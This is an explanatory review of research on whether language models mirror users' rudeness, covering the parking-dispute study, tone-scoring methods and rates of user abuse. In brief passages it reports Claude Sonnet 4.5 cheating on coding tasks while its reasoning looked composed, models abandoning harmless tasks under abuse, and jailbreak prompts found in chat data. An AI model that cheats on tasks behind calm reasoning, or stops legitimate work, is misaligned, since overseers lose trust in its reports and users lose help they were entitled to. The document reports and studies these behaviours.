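# Whether language models mirror users' rudeness, hostility and emotional tone

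## What would it mean for a language model to mirror a user's tone?

Tone mirroring is a shift in a language model's reply towards the emotional tone or rudeness of the message it answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People swear at these assistants, plead with them, threaten them and thank them. Linguists, computer scientists and the companies that build the models have studied how this affects the replies, but they have often used similar terms for quite different measurements.

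Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a program, gets the same error again and calls the assistant a useless idiot. The plainest form of tone mirroring would be for the assistant to call the user an idiot in return. Replying "Always a pleasure to work with someone so patient" would also count as mirroring. This is implied impoliteness, rudeness that the reader has to infer from sarcasm or insinuation. In a compensating reply, the assistant would correct the faulty line and keep an even tone. In an appeasing reply, it would apologise at length, agree that it is useless and leave the error unfixed.

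The remaining possibility is that the model withdraws. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines hard disengagement as an unconditional statement that the assistant will not continue, with no way to resume. In soft withdrawal, the assistant steps back from the task but lets the user resume later, for instance by offering to look at the code another time.

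How these replies should be grouped depends on what one cares about. If only politeness matters, the long apology belongs with the calm correction. A scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) groups it with the insult instead, because the guide scores composure. Collapsing into apologies and lashing out both count as failures, while calm help or a calmly stated boundary counts as success. Sarcasm also may not be milder than a direct insult. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) cite a small earlier study by Culpeper in which people tended to judge unconventional rudeness as worse than conventional rudeness.

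### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes the conversation so far, including its unfinished reply, as input and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The words "useless idiot" and the report of the error are both part of that input, and they remain part of it for later replies as long as they are kept in the conversation.

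The same message can draw different replies on different runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had copies of a model play Werewolf, a party game of accusation and voting, and then replayed single days of each game. Even when they changed nobody's wording, 14.2% of the other players' votes came out differently. A single screenshot of a chatbot being rude or kind is therefore weak evidence about mirroring. A model mirrors a user's tone if its own tone changes in response, and testing this takes repeated runs and a comparison with its replies to the same request in neutral words.

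The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of mostly human writing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that this takes some grasp of emotion, since an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a chosen manner. Much of it relies on human feedback. People rank several replies to the same message, the developer trains a second model to predict those rankings, and the chat model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. If the people ranking replies prefer polite responses to insults, the model shifts towards responding politely when insulted. But developers cannot foresee every conversation, and Anthropic suggests that in situations post-training didn't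 cover, a model may fall back on the human behaviour it learned in pretraining.

A developer can also steer a trained model with a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions before the user's messages. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used one that told the model to act as an AI tutor for multiple-choice questions, reason step by step and end with a line in a fixed format. System prompts complicate any comparison between models. Guey and colleagues supplied none in their tests of abuse, but could not rule out that the companies running the models had added their own.

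### Reciprocity between people

Mirroring by a language model can be compared with mirroring in human conversation, which linguists have described fairly exactly. In *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, Culpeper and Tantucci (2021) proposed that speakers feel moral pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they receive, or expect, from the other person. They describe this as a kind of bookkeeping, in which a polite request creates a credit that polite compliance balances, and an insult creates a debit that a counter-insult settles. The pressure varies with context, above all with power. In classrooms, for example, they found that a polite turn often gets a less polite one in return.

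Their quantitative evidence came from requests. Using tests with informants and searches of recorded language, they found that matching was by far the most common pattern and that people saw mismatches as clear deviations.

Many people answer insults calmly, which is consistent with the principle because it describes a pressure that people can resist. Tantucci and Culpeper call a calm answer a meaningful departure that depends on the principle. Someone who visibly declines to retaliate takes the moral high ground only because everyone present expected retaliation. A principle that allows for both returned and unreturned insults could end up ruling nothing out, but this one is testable because it implies that matching is more common than mismatching and that people notice mismatches. The 2021 evidence on requests supported both claims.

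Almost nobody had checked whether the principle held for insults. Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, tested it on matched sets of online and face-to-face exchanges, mapping who answered whom as a network. They found little difference in how much impoliteness the two settings contained, despite the internet's reputation, and in both, people met impoliteness with impoliteness. The settings differed in how quarrels escalated and in the roles of third parties, sarcasm and echoing the other person's words. In the face-to-face disputes, according to Tantucci and Culpeper's summary, each speaker roughly matched the previous one's rudeness while the general level rose. People attacked by several others at once tended to retaliate less.

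Those face-to-face disputes, which Tantucci and Culpeper later replayed to ChatGPT, came from YouTube clips that their uploaders had labelled rude or nasty. A quarrel that one person quickly defused is unlikely to be among them. The clips are therefore better evidence of how insults follow one another once an argument has started than of how often people retaliate when provoked.

A person's calm reply to hostility counts as a departure because people feel pressure to respond in kind, but a model may be calm simply because post-training gave it that manner with everyone. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studied chatbots in conversation with people who had posted toxic comments. Trolling or hostility occurred in 21% of the conversations, and the bots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging the person to reflect. These are compensating replies from real conversations, but the bots were meant to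 get people to reflect, so they are a poor guide to how a coding assistant would respond to the same abuse.

### Tone, accuracy, willingness and action

To find out what the "useless idiot" insult did, a researcher could look at the tone of the reply or at its accuracy, which here means whether the new code works. A third outcome is willingness, meaning whether the assistant keeps working or, in a different kind of experiment, whether it complies with a request it would normally refuse. If the assistant is an agent, a model that can run commands, edit files or send messages by itself, a researcher could also look at its actions. Willingness needs particular care because continuing a harmless task is usually what the developer wants, while giving in to a harmful request is a failure.

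Users can also be hostile or emotional in different ways. Affective hostility means insults, threats and swearing directed at the model. Coercive hostility means aggressive demands or false claims of authority that aim to force the model to comply. Emotional framing is broader and need not be hostile. It covers any words that express or invoke an emotion without changing the task, such as a plea that the user's job depends on the answer.

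A model can change on one of these outcomes but not on another. Guey and colleagues put eight models through 48 conversations each, in which a user with a harmless task moved over five turns from a neutral request to sustained abuse. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had disengaged for good in 24 of its 48 conversations, typically with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." It did not object to the user's tone in any of the 48 final replies. That line would count as calm in a study of tone but as a refusal in a study of willingness to help. A model can also offer help without working on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 said it was available to help in all 48 final replies but did visible work on a task in eight.

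When a prompt's tone changes, a model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while other features of its answers change. Kumar and Dobariya placed seven different openings, from flattery to threats, before 570 multiple-choice questions. On two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, accuracy stayed within a range of 1.5 percentage points, while average answer length varied by 23% and 13%, respectively. The differences in length are hard to interpret because the opening they labelled "rude" also told the model not to give any extra text. A shorter answer to it may simply follow that instruction and have nothing to do with rudeness.

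A reply's manner can also change while its substance stays the same. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took online comments telling people that they had behaved badly and had a model rewrite them to engage more openly with the other person's view. The rewrites scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on the researchers' receptiveness scale and kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases. No hostile users took part, so the study is evidence that text can be changed in this way, but it doesn't test how a model responds when attacked.

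The difference between a model's tone and its actions matters most for safety. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with the concept of desperation. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often on coding tasks whose requirements it could not honestly meet. In some of those cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone checking only for signs of agitation would have missed the cheating.

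Studies that fold several outcomes into one number lose these distinctions. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish on prompts of varying politeness, and gave each reply a quality score, the plain average of eight measures that each run from 0 to 1:

$$Q = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} S_i$$

One of the eight is freedom from toxicity, and the others include coherence, depth, conciseness and readability. A 0.4 rise in a reply's toxicity lowers its total score by 0.05, and a 0.4 gain in conciseness cancels that loss. If such a score drops after a run of rude messages, readers cannot tell from the drop alone whether the model became ruder, vaguer or harder to read.

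### How researchers score tone

The simplest way to score tone is with a word list. The widely used VADER rates a text from −1 to +1 according to the emotional charge of its words and a few rules for combining them. Kumar and Dobariya ran it on their own openings. Asking whether the model is "completely stupid" scored −0.10 and a merely curt opening scored −0.09, so the scores barely separated insult from impatience. Sarcasm is even harder for word lists because it can consist of pleasant words, as when someone says "thank you so very much" to a person who has just dented their car. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that VADER and a similar tool came close to human raters on average across about 500 sentences, but made larger errors on individual sentences than language models did.

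Human coders can take context into account. Tantucci and Culpeper scored each turn of a dispute by hand. They gave two points for every stock insulting construction, one for each impolite word and one for aiming it at "you", then adjusted for length. Before that adjustment, "idiot" scores 3, "fucking idiot" 4 and "you fucking idiot" 5. They recorded sarcasm separately from the score. On a sample of the data, their coders' agreement was 0.87 for the counted features and 0.74 for yes-or-no judgements such as whether a turn was sarcastic, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of that agreement comes from counting features rather than judging how offensive a remark feels. The raters Vaugrante and Hagendorff recruited agreed less on how toxic a sentence was (0.68) than on whether it was positive or negative (0.86).

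Most recent work uses another language model to score the reply. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 120 versions of such a judge on each of the two tasks and found them mostly accurate, with scores on average 0.11 points from human ratings on a seven-point scale. On toxicity, the judges did far better than two standard automatic classifiers. But changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 caused the most trouble, probably because judges treat its zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of hostility in identical replies because they used different rating scales.

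A judge can also miss indirect remarks. The one Li and colleagues used matched human labels on 91% of remarks whose politeness strategy two annotators had agreed on. On a second dataset, of feedback about other people's performances, it recognised only one of 14 indirect remarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the labelling, because the annotators there knew what the speaker really thought and could hear the criticism in "It was interesting". That explanation is reasonable, but sarcasm often depends on this sort of background knowledge, so a judge given only the words may label a sneer as a calm reply.

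## Do models answer hostility with hostility?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a study by Tantucci and Culpeper, in which ChatGPT supplied lines for the people in five filmed arguments about parking. Some of its later lines contained swearing and threats. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, which publicised the study, claimed that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". But nobody in the experiment insulted ChatGPT itself. The few studies of users being rude to the model mostly describe shorter, cooler or calmer replies, and none gives a good count of how often the model returned an insult.

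### The parking disputes

The disputes come from face-to-face recordings that Culpeper and colleagues had analysed a year earlier, so the researchers could compare the model's lines with what people really said. They went through each dispute turn by turn, giving ChatGPT the setting, the people involved, everything said so far and the latest turn. Then they asked for "the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", filling in the speakers' letters and turn numbers, and afterwards asked the model to explain its answer. The next step always continued with the real recording, so ChatGPT's lines never changed the course of an argument.

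Written as a formula, their rudeness score for each turn is:

$$\text{score} = 2C + W + P + L$$

Here $C$ is the number of stock insulting constructions, $W$ is the number of impolite words, and $P$ is 1 if the turn addresses the other person as "you". $L$ is the turn's length in words, rescaled so that a turn of average length gets 0 and a turn one standard deviation longer gets 1.

"You fucking idiot" scores 5 before the adjustment for length, $L$. In the paper's worked examples, $L$ is −1.3 for a one-word turn and −0.4 for a six-word turn. It should therefore be about −0.9 for this three-word insult, which would bring the score to about 4.1.

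Length counts for a lot in this formula. A 24-word turn scores 2.6 for its length alone, even if nothing in it is rude, while a bare "Idiot!" scores 1.7. The researchers treat length as a sign of effort, which makes sense for a tirade, but it also means that a patient explanation can score as ruder than a short insult.

The averages in the paper's appendix work out as follows.

| Measure | ChatGPT's turns | People's turns |
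|---|---|---|
| Average rudeness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Turns with implied impoliteness | 27% | 9% |

People were ruder overall, by 0.53 points (β in the paper). The appendix gives a 95% credible interval of 0.08 to 0.97, meaning that under the researchers' statistical model there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The main text instead gives 0.04 to 0.73, which comes from another row of the appendix table. Both ranges exclude zero, so the error doesn't change the result.

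More seriously, the formula leaves out sarcasm and other implied impoliteness, which ChatGPT used about three times as often as the people did. The score therefore misses much of ChatGPT's rudeness while capturing most of the people's. ChatGPT clearly swore less, but listeners may not have found its lines less offensive, since Culpeper had earlier found that people tend to judge unconventional rudeness more harshly.

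One parking dispute shows the difference. A driver asked the man filming him what the parking had to do with him, and the man swore repeatedly about drivers taking up the space. In the man's place, ChatGPT wrote "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate". The driver then threatened to smash the man's glasses into his face. The man swore at him again, while ChatGPT wrote "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

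Occasionally the model was ruder than the person, though on average it was less rude. Later in the same dispute, a woman joined in by saying "Excuse me" and asking whether the other person could move, please. In ChatGPT's version, she opened with "Jesus, get a grip" and told him that this was a parking space and not a war zone. Lancaster University's claim that AI can eventually go one step further than people is based on cases like this one.

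ChatGPT's lines also became ruder as the disputes went on. Its score rose by 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every 12 or 13 turns. Its insults came to include "you speccy little gobshite", and one of its characters swore to key another's car. The main text gives the interval for this slope as 0.1 to 0.14, which cannot be right because it excludes the estimate. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the main text is probably missing a zero. Under the corrected interval, a one-point rise could take anywhere from about seven turns to 100. The data support some increase, but its rate is very uncertain.

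### Was ChatGPT retaliating?

The model's task was to write a character, giving the words a particular person would plausibly say next. A character in a shouting match will plausibly shout, so a hostile line does not show that the model itself was hostile, just as an angry line in a screenplay does not show that the screenwriter was angry.

ChatGPT's explanations of its choices fit this reading. In one, it gave speaker C two options, to escalate or to justify himself. In another, it said C was mocking A to win the disapproval of onlookers. In the explanations the paper prints, ChatGPT never presents itself as a party to the quarrel. These explanations are also generated text, though, and may not describe how the model arrived at a line.

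Tantucci and Culpeper anticipate some of this. They stress that they asked ChatGPT only to respond to each turn, not to reproduce the human conversations, and that nobody told it how to respond. This answers the simplest objection, that they told ChatGPT to be insulting. But ChatGPT was still replying as a named speaker in someone else's argument. To test retaliation, the researchers would have needed to address the insults to ChatGPT and let it answer as itself.

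Other work suggests that models behave differently when they speak for someone else. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models write replies in the name of real social media users and scored the replies for toxicity. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. Without samples of a user's writing, the models produced few toxic replies. When the prompt included the user's past tweets, nearly all the models overshot, and their replies were typically more toxic than the middle of the range in those tweets. The increase came from the writing samples, since no one had been rude to the models in either condition.

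This seems to conflict with the parking disputes, where ChatGPT was milder than the people it stood in for. Tantucci and Sparvoli (2025), in *AI, be less 'stereotypical'*, found that ChatGPT can simulate and even exaggerate engagement in dialogue, but with a narrower vocabulary and more repetitive moves than people use. That could reconcile the two results if a model asked to voice an angry person writes a stock angry person, who is ruder than most people on social media but milder than someone shouting in a parking dispute. Neither study tested that explanation.

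The rise in rudeness also has several possible explanations. Tantucci and Culpeper argue that the conversation built up in ChatGPT's "working memory" and gradually overrode its safeguards. However, the human disputes were also getting ruder, and ChatGPT was given every human turn. Its score would have risen even if it had only matched the rudeness of the previous turn each time. It might equally have followed the general pattern of filmed arguments, which get worse as they go on, so that a plausible line three minutes in differs from one in the first ten seconds.

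The regression behind the slope can't separate these possibilities because it relates the rudeness of ChatGPT's lines to the turn number without accounting for the rudeness of the turn each line answers. The rudeness scores also partly reflect length, since longer turns automatically score higher and the researchers list longer turns among the ways the model's replies became ruder.

A few simple experiments would have helped. If ChatGPT produced the same threat when given a late, vicious turn without the earlier argument, accumulated memory would not be needed to explain it. Tantucci and Culpeper's account would gain support if ChatGPT's lines became ruder over a long dispute in which the people stayed equally rude throughout. Running each step several times would also show how much of the change was due to chance, since the paper analyses only one line per step.

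The evidence for matching has a different weakness, which is imprecision. Tantucci and Culpeper report that ChatGPT kept up a steady balance of reciprocity, as people did, because the two did not differ credibly on their reciprocity measure. The estimated difference was 0.10, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65. That interval includes zero, but also differences as large as the 0.53 points that the researchers treat as a real gap in overall rudeness, so the result is weak support for saying that the model and the people behaved alike.

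An average error close to zero would not show that a model matches the rudeness of the turns it answers. A model that gave every reply the same moderate rudeness would be too rude after mild turns and too mild after vicious ones, and these errors could cancel out. To show reciprocity, the researchers would need to find that ruder turns drew ruder replies.

They also report that rudeness fell after implied impoliteness in both the human and the ChatGPT data, and suggest that the model used sarcasm to dampen conflict. Sarcasm may have calmed people in the human recordings, but ChatGPT's sarcasm can't have, because nobody in those disputes heard it.

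Finally, the sample is small and narrow, with five disputes, all about parking, and examples from British car parks. The two researchers coded ChatGPT's lines themselves, and they knew which lines came from the model because they had collected them. Their agreement on a sample was good, but a shared expectation could have biased them both in the same direction. This risk is greatest for sarcasm, because spotting it takes judgement, and the study's most distinctive result depends on it.

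The study still shows that GPT-4o's safety training did not stop it from writing insults and a threat of criminal damage when the context called for them, although it sometimes asked for confirmation that the material was part of an academic project. This matters to anyone who uses a model to draft replies in a real dispute. Someone who pastes in an angry exchange with a neighbour and asks what to say next is making much the same request as the researchers did, and may send the answer.

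### The "AI moral dilemma"

Tantucci and Culpeper draw a much broader conclusion, that once a conversation turns hostile, a language model cannot both be like a human and keep to its moral rules. They argue that developers build models to talk as people do and to adapt to the conversation. People tend to return rudeness, so a model that imitates them faithfully will return it too. But developers also train models to avoid verbal aggression. The researchers call this conflict the AI moral dilemma and consider it inescapable.

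They also argue that no single set of criteria could settle when a harsh reply is wrong, because standards of acceptable behaviour differ between and within cultures and depend on small details of a situation. They think policymakers should openly debate the risks of building machines that do what humans do, because removing the tension altogether is probably utopian. They are especially concerned about robots and about governments that take advice from AI.

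The first argument depends on what "like a human" means. Nurses, teachers and call-centre workers are human too, and they put up with abuse every day without returning it. Under Tantucci and Culpeper's own principle, reciprocity is a pressure that people can resist, so a model that imitates people could also answer an insult calmly. Post-training is meant to select one manner from the many that the model has learned. Whether it does so reliably has to be tested, and results from one retired model across five disputes can't show that it never will.

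A person can also want both behaviours without contradiction. A novelist may want a model to write a convincing row between two drivers. If she then swears at the model because the dialogue is wooden, she probably wants a better draft and no swearing back. A model could handle each request appropriately. A weaker version of the dilemma remains when the two contexts are hard to tell apart, for instance when a user spends an hour in a hostile role-play and stops making clear which insults belong to the story.

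The second argument is stronger, but it also applies to human institutions. A football crowd and a courtroom have different standards for insults, and people handle the difference with local rules and judgement. People can disagree about borderline cases and still agree that a homework assistant should not threaten to damage a child's bicycle.

OpenAI gave a narrower response. A spokesperson told Euronews that the conversations came from GPT-4o, an old model that is no longer available (Desmarais, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*). The company added that it had since updated its default systems and made the model more reliable in long conversations. This is a good reason not to assume the results apply to current versions of ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not address whether the researchers had interpreted the old results correctly, or provide figures for how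 a newer model would do on the same disputes. Because GPT-4o is unavailable, other researchers can't repeat the original experiment on it.

*Pragmatics beyond Humans* raises a similar caution from within the study of language. It uses the word "substitutionalism" for several habits in research on language models, including treating one model as though it were AI in general and replacing human participants with models. The criticism was not written about the parking disputes, but the first habit is easy to find in the coverage of them. In Lancaster University's announcement, Tantucci said, "When humans escalate, AI, we found, can escalate too", although the finding came from one model, GPT-4o, generating replies on behalf of other people.

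### When the user is rude to the model

In *Human–computer pragmatics trialled*, Quan and Chen (2025) tested a more ordinary situation by asking ChatGPT 4.0 200 of their own questions at four levels of politeness. They analysed the language and sentiment of its answers and found that less polite questions tended to get shorter and less positive ones. Tantucci and Culpeper, who discuss the study, describe ChatGPT as doing less than usual rather than being clearly impolite in return.

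This resembles the way a person becomes curt after taking offence. It counts here as mild tone mirroring because the answers became cooler, like the questions. Quan and Chen tentatively suggest that ChatGPT draws on common human habits of communication. But blunt questions are usually shorter and give less context than courteous ones, so a model may write a shorter answer simply because it has less to respond to. The drop in positive wording could also come from leaving out pleasantries that a polite question invites, such as "I'd be happy to help". The result is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT did not commonly answer rude questions with hostility, but weaker evidence that rudeness itself made it less forthcoming.

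Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, appears to find that GPT-4 becomes more positive when the user is negative. Bardol wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions and ran each version once in March 2025. The paper reports an "emotional rebound", in which negative prompts mostly drew neutral or positive answers.

But the negative prompts were not hostile. A typical one expressed doubt that coffee improves concentration and asked whether the model agreed. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, judging whether each took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. Even a friendly reply would count as negative if it denied that coffee helps. The study is therefore better evidence of whether GPT-4 agreed with a leading question than of its tone.

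Bardol's figures also conflict with one another. The abstract gives about 14% as the share of negative prompts that got negative answers, but that is the share for all 156 prompts. The main table lists 11.5% for negative prompts (six of 52), while the text just below it gives 14 of 52. Only the count of 14 agrees with the paper's total of 21 negative answers.

Bardol [14] reports that GPT-4 gave negative answers to 27% of negative prompts, 12% of neutral ones and 2% of positive ones. The answers leaned the same way as the prompts, which is hard to call a rebound. Bardol also reports that the effect disappeared on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, but the table for those topics shows negative answers to 67% of negative prompts and only 8% of neutral ones.

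### Hostility in real conversations

Records of real use avoid artificial prompts but make it harder to identify cause and effect. *ShareChat* (2025) used two automatic classifiers to measure toxicity in conversations from five chatbot platforms. Depending on the classifier, 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations contained toxic messages from the user, and 3.0% to 5.8% contained toxic replies from the model.

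The paper also claims that models mirror users' toxicity within each platform. As evidence, it correlates the average toxicity of the user's messages in each conversation with the average toxicity of the model's replies. This correlation would appear if models returned insults, but also if they fulfilled requests for a vulgar joke or an abusive speech for a villain. Averaging over a whole conversation hides the order of the messages, so the model may have used offensive language first. The two classifiers also disagree systematically. On most platforms, one found more toxicity in the users' messages and the other found more in the models' replies.

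Chatbots can also influence how users behave. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, the field study of people who had posted toxic comments, hostility appeared in 29% of conversations in the first wave. The researchers then changed how the chatbots approached people, and the share in the second wave was 11%. Other things may have differed between the waves, but the drop suggests that some of the hostility was a reaction to the bot. A correlation between rude users and rude models could therefore partly reflect users reacting to the model.

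Models can also pick up a user's swearing without any hostility towards the user. In *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing"), Max Viltovsky (Вильтовский) describes how a TechRadar journalist complained to ChatGPT about characters in a television series, and it agreed with him in stronger language. Some Reddit users who reported that ChatGPT had started to swear said it was copying their style, but another had never sworn at it and still got swearing. These are anecdotes, and they conflict on whether the model copies the user. But a classifier that looks for swear words could easily count a friendly conversation like the journalist's as mutual abuse.

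### Do current models return insults?

No published test from 2026 appears to report how often a current model insults a user who has insulted it, though several come close. Guey and colleagues, for example, tested how eight models responded to repeated abuse. They recorded whether the models withdrew, kept working or objected to the user's tone, but had no category for returning an insult.

The scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* names hostile replies to hostility, but gives them the same label as collapsing into apologies, so a model that often fails by this standard may be doing either. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues scored the toxicity of replies, which is closer to a direct measure, though a toxicity score does not show whom a remark was aimed at.

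The broadest indirect evidence comes from *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 60 models from 13 companies on the same scripted conversations between June and September 2026. In one conversation, a user who claims to teach mathematics insists over four turns that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous when the model disagrees. Parikh ran this conversation twice with each model, for about 120 attempts. The study mainly examined whether the models gave up the correct answer, but Parikh also labelled the manner in which they held firm or gave in.

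None of the 17 labels for manner covers returning the user's contempt. Parikh developed the labels from a close reading of 40 of the transcripts, with a later check for passages that no label had caught. If models had regularly sneered back at the maths teacher, a label for it would probably have emerged. A handful of sarcastic remarks could still have been lost when Parikh merged 97 initial labels into the final 17.

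The labels that did emerge describe other ways of handling a difficult user. Across all the scenes, Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feeling, give a warning and offer an alternative, while OpenAI's models did less of all three. Google's models were more likely to mention being an AI when a user asked them to do something they should not. Most of this would count as compensating. But the user in the maths scene was contemptuous about a fact, which is milder than sustained personal abuse. Parikh's system prompt also told every model to reply briefly in plain conversational prose, which may have limited both warmth and sarcasm.

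A calm reply is also ambiguous, because the model might not have registered the insult. Recognising rudeness is a separate ability from returning it, and Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre examined it in an exploratory study, *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?* (2025). Tantucci and Culpeper cite work by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT did poorly at detecting unintentional insults, apparently because it avoided firm claims about what a speaker had meant. An open insult such as "useless idiot" is easy to detect, but a pleasant answer to a sarcastic "brilliant work, as always" could mean that the model ignored the sarcasm or took the words as praise.

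A proper test would send current models both open and sarcastic insults, ask the models separately whether they recognised the insults, and score the replies for open and implied rudeness aimed at the user. Guey and colleagues kept all 2,240 replies from their tests, so someone could start by counting the insults in those.

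## What happens when users keep insulting an assistant?

Few messages to AI assistants contain abuse, but a large minority of users seem to swear at one eventually. When researchers abused models for several turns, some models kept working, some offered to help but didn't, and some said they were leaving.

People insulted machines long before ChatGPT existed. In 2008, Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam described how people lost their inhibitions with virtual conversation partners, and later researchers often found sexist abuse of chatbots that presented as women. A 2019 UNESCO report took its title, *I'd Blush if I Could*, from a reply Apple's Siri used to give to a sexist insult. Zeng, Hasan and He point out in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) that this research relied on small laboratory collections and came before assistants built on language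 models.

### How often and when people abuse assistants

Zeng and colleagues searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, which contained about 1.5 million user messages and were recorded between April and August 2023. The conversations came from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. Visitors to these sites often test a model's limits, so the rates may not apply to everyday use.

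The researchers used two detectors. One was a list of word patterns for swearing, insults, threats, identity hate, aggressive demands, false claims of authority, sexual pressure and jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model drop its safety rules). The other used harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which were included in the data. Together, they flagged 3.00% of user messages.

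Many of these flags were false alarms. A user who wants a rude sentence translated has to type it, and a horror story may well contain a threat. Zeng and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 read samples of the flagged messages and judge whether the user was really mistreating the assistant. They then multiplied the number of flags in each group by the share judged to be real mistreatment, roughly as follows.

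| Which detector flagged the message | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Those 13,470 messages are 0.90% of all user messages, with a 95% interval of 0.82% to 0.99%.

Most of that 0.90% is jailbreaks and sexual pressure. Multiplying each category's flags by the share judged genuine gives about 0.35% of messages for jailbreaks and 0.32% for sexual pressure. Swearing, insults and threats together come to only 0.13%, or about one message in 780. Abuse that only the harassment labels caught could add another 0.07%. A better estimate is therefore that these users insulted or threatened a model in one or two messages per thousand.

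The detectors also missed some cases. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If they were representative, the true rate would be around one message in seven, but all 29 came from one small part of the data. All four cases involved pressure for particular content or role-play, so they give little reason to raise the estimate for insults.

Coercive hostility tends to come at the start of a conversation. The patterns for jailbreaks, aggressive demands and false authority flagged 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. The 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 different texts, so many users evidently used a ready-made prompt.

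Users' hostility becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Flags for swearing, insults, threats and hate rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. The share also rose when Zeng and colleagues looked only at conversations with at least twelve user messages, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, so the increase isn't only because angrier people have longer conversations.

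These percentages still include false alarms, and only about one affective flag in seven was genuine. Growing frustration is the obvious explanation for the rise, but role-play and fiction would also contribute to it if they become cruder as they go on. Checking samples of early and late messages separately would show how much of the rise is real abuse.

Figures for everyday use look much higher. In November 2026 the analytics company Searchable published an analysis of eight million messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the year to September 2026. It mainly found that 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted one of these assistants in the past year, according to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026). In a survey described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% admitted swearing at chatbots, but the survey relied on people's memories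 and was not limited to one year.

A third of users can be abusive even if hardly any messages are. Suppose that one message in 780 is abusive and that people lapse at random. Someone who sends 300 messages in a year then has about a one-in-three chance of doing it at least once:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{780}\right)^{300}\approx 0.32$$

The close match with Searchable's 33% is partly luck, because real lapses probably cluster on a few bad days and the 2023 visitors were not typical users. Still, the match shows that the two kinds of figure are compatible.

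Searchable also counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that users typed or said, which is harder to reconcile with the 2023 data. If messages average 20 words, that is about one derogatory word every 26 messages. People with work to finish may well swear more than people comparing models out of curiosity. But a count of swear words can also include swearing that isn't aimed at the assistant, such as "this bloody spreadsheet". In Zeng and colleagues' sample, only 11.5% of the messages flagged for swearing were abuse of the assistant.

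### Do some models provoke more hostility than others?

Some models in the 2023 data received far more hostility than others. Among the 24 with at least 2,000 conversations, the share of conversations with a harassment label ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. This difference may come from what people used each model for rather than from how the models behaved.

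A model may receive hostile messages because it attracts certain users and requests, which Zeng and colleagues call selection, or because its replies provoke hostility, which they call elicitation. To separate the two, they compared users' first messages, sent before the model has replied, with later messages.

The share of users' first messages with a harassment label ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models. For messages sent after a reply, it ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. The spread between models, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average, was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for later ones. Copied prompts explain part of this gap, because one popular jailbreak can count hundreds of times toward a model's share. With duplicate openings removed, the spread in first messages fell to 0.88, still twice the figure for later messages. Most of the difference between models therefore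 existed before they replied.

But this result is based on harassment labels, and judging by the audit figures, only about 13% of the messages with those labels were aimed at the assistant. Much of the rest consisted of requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where people go for that material than of which assistants they insult.

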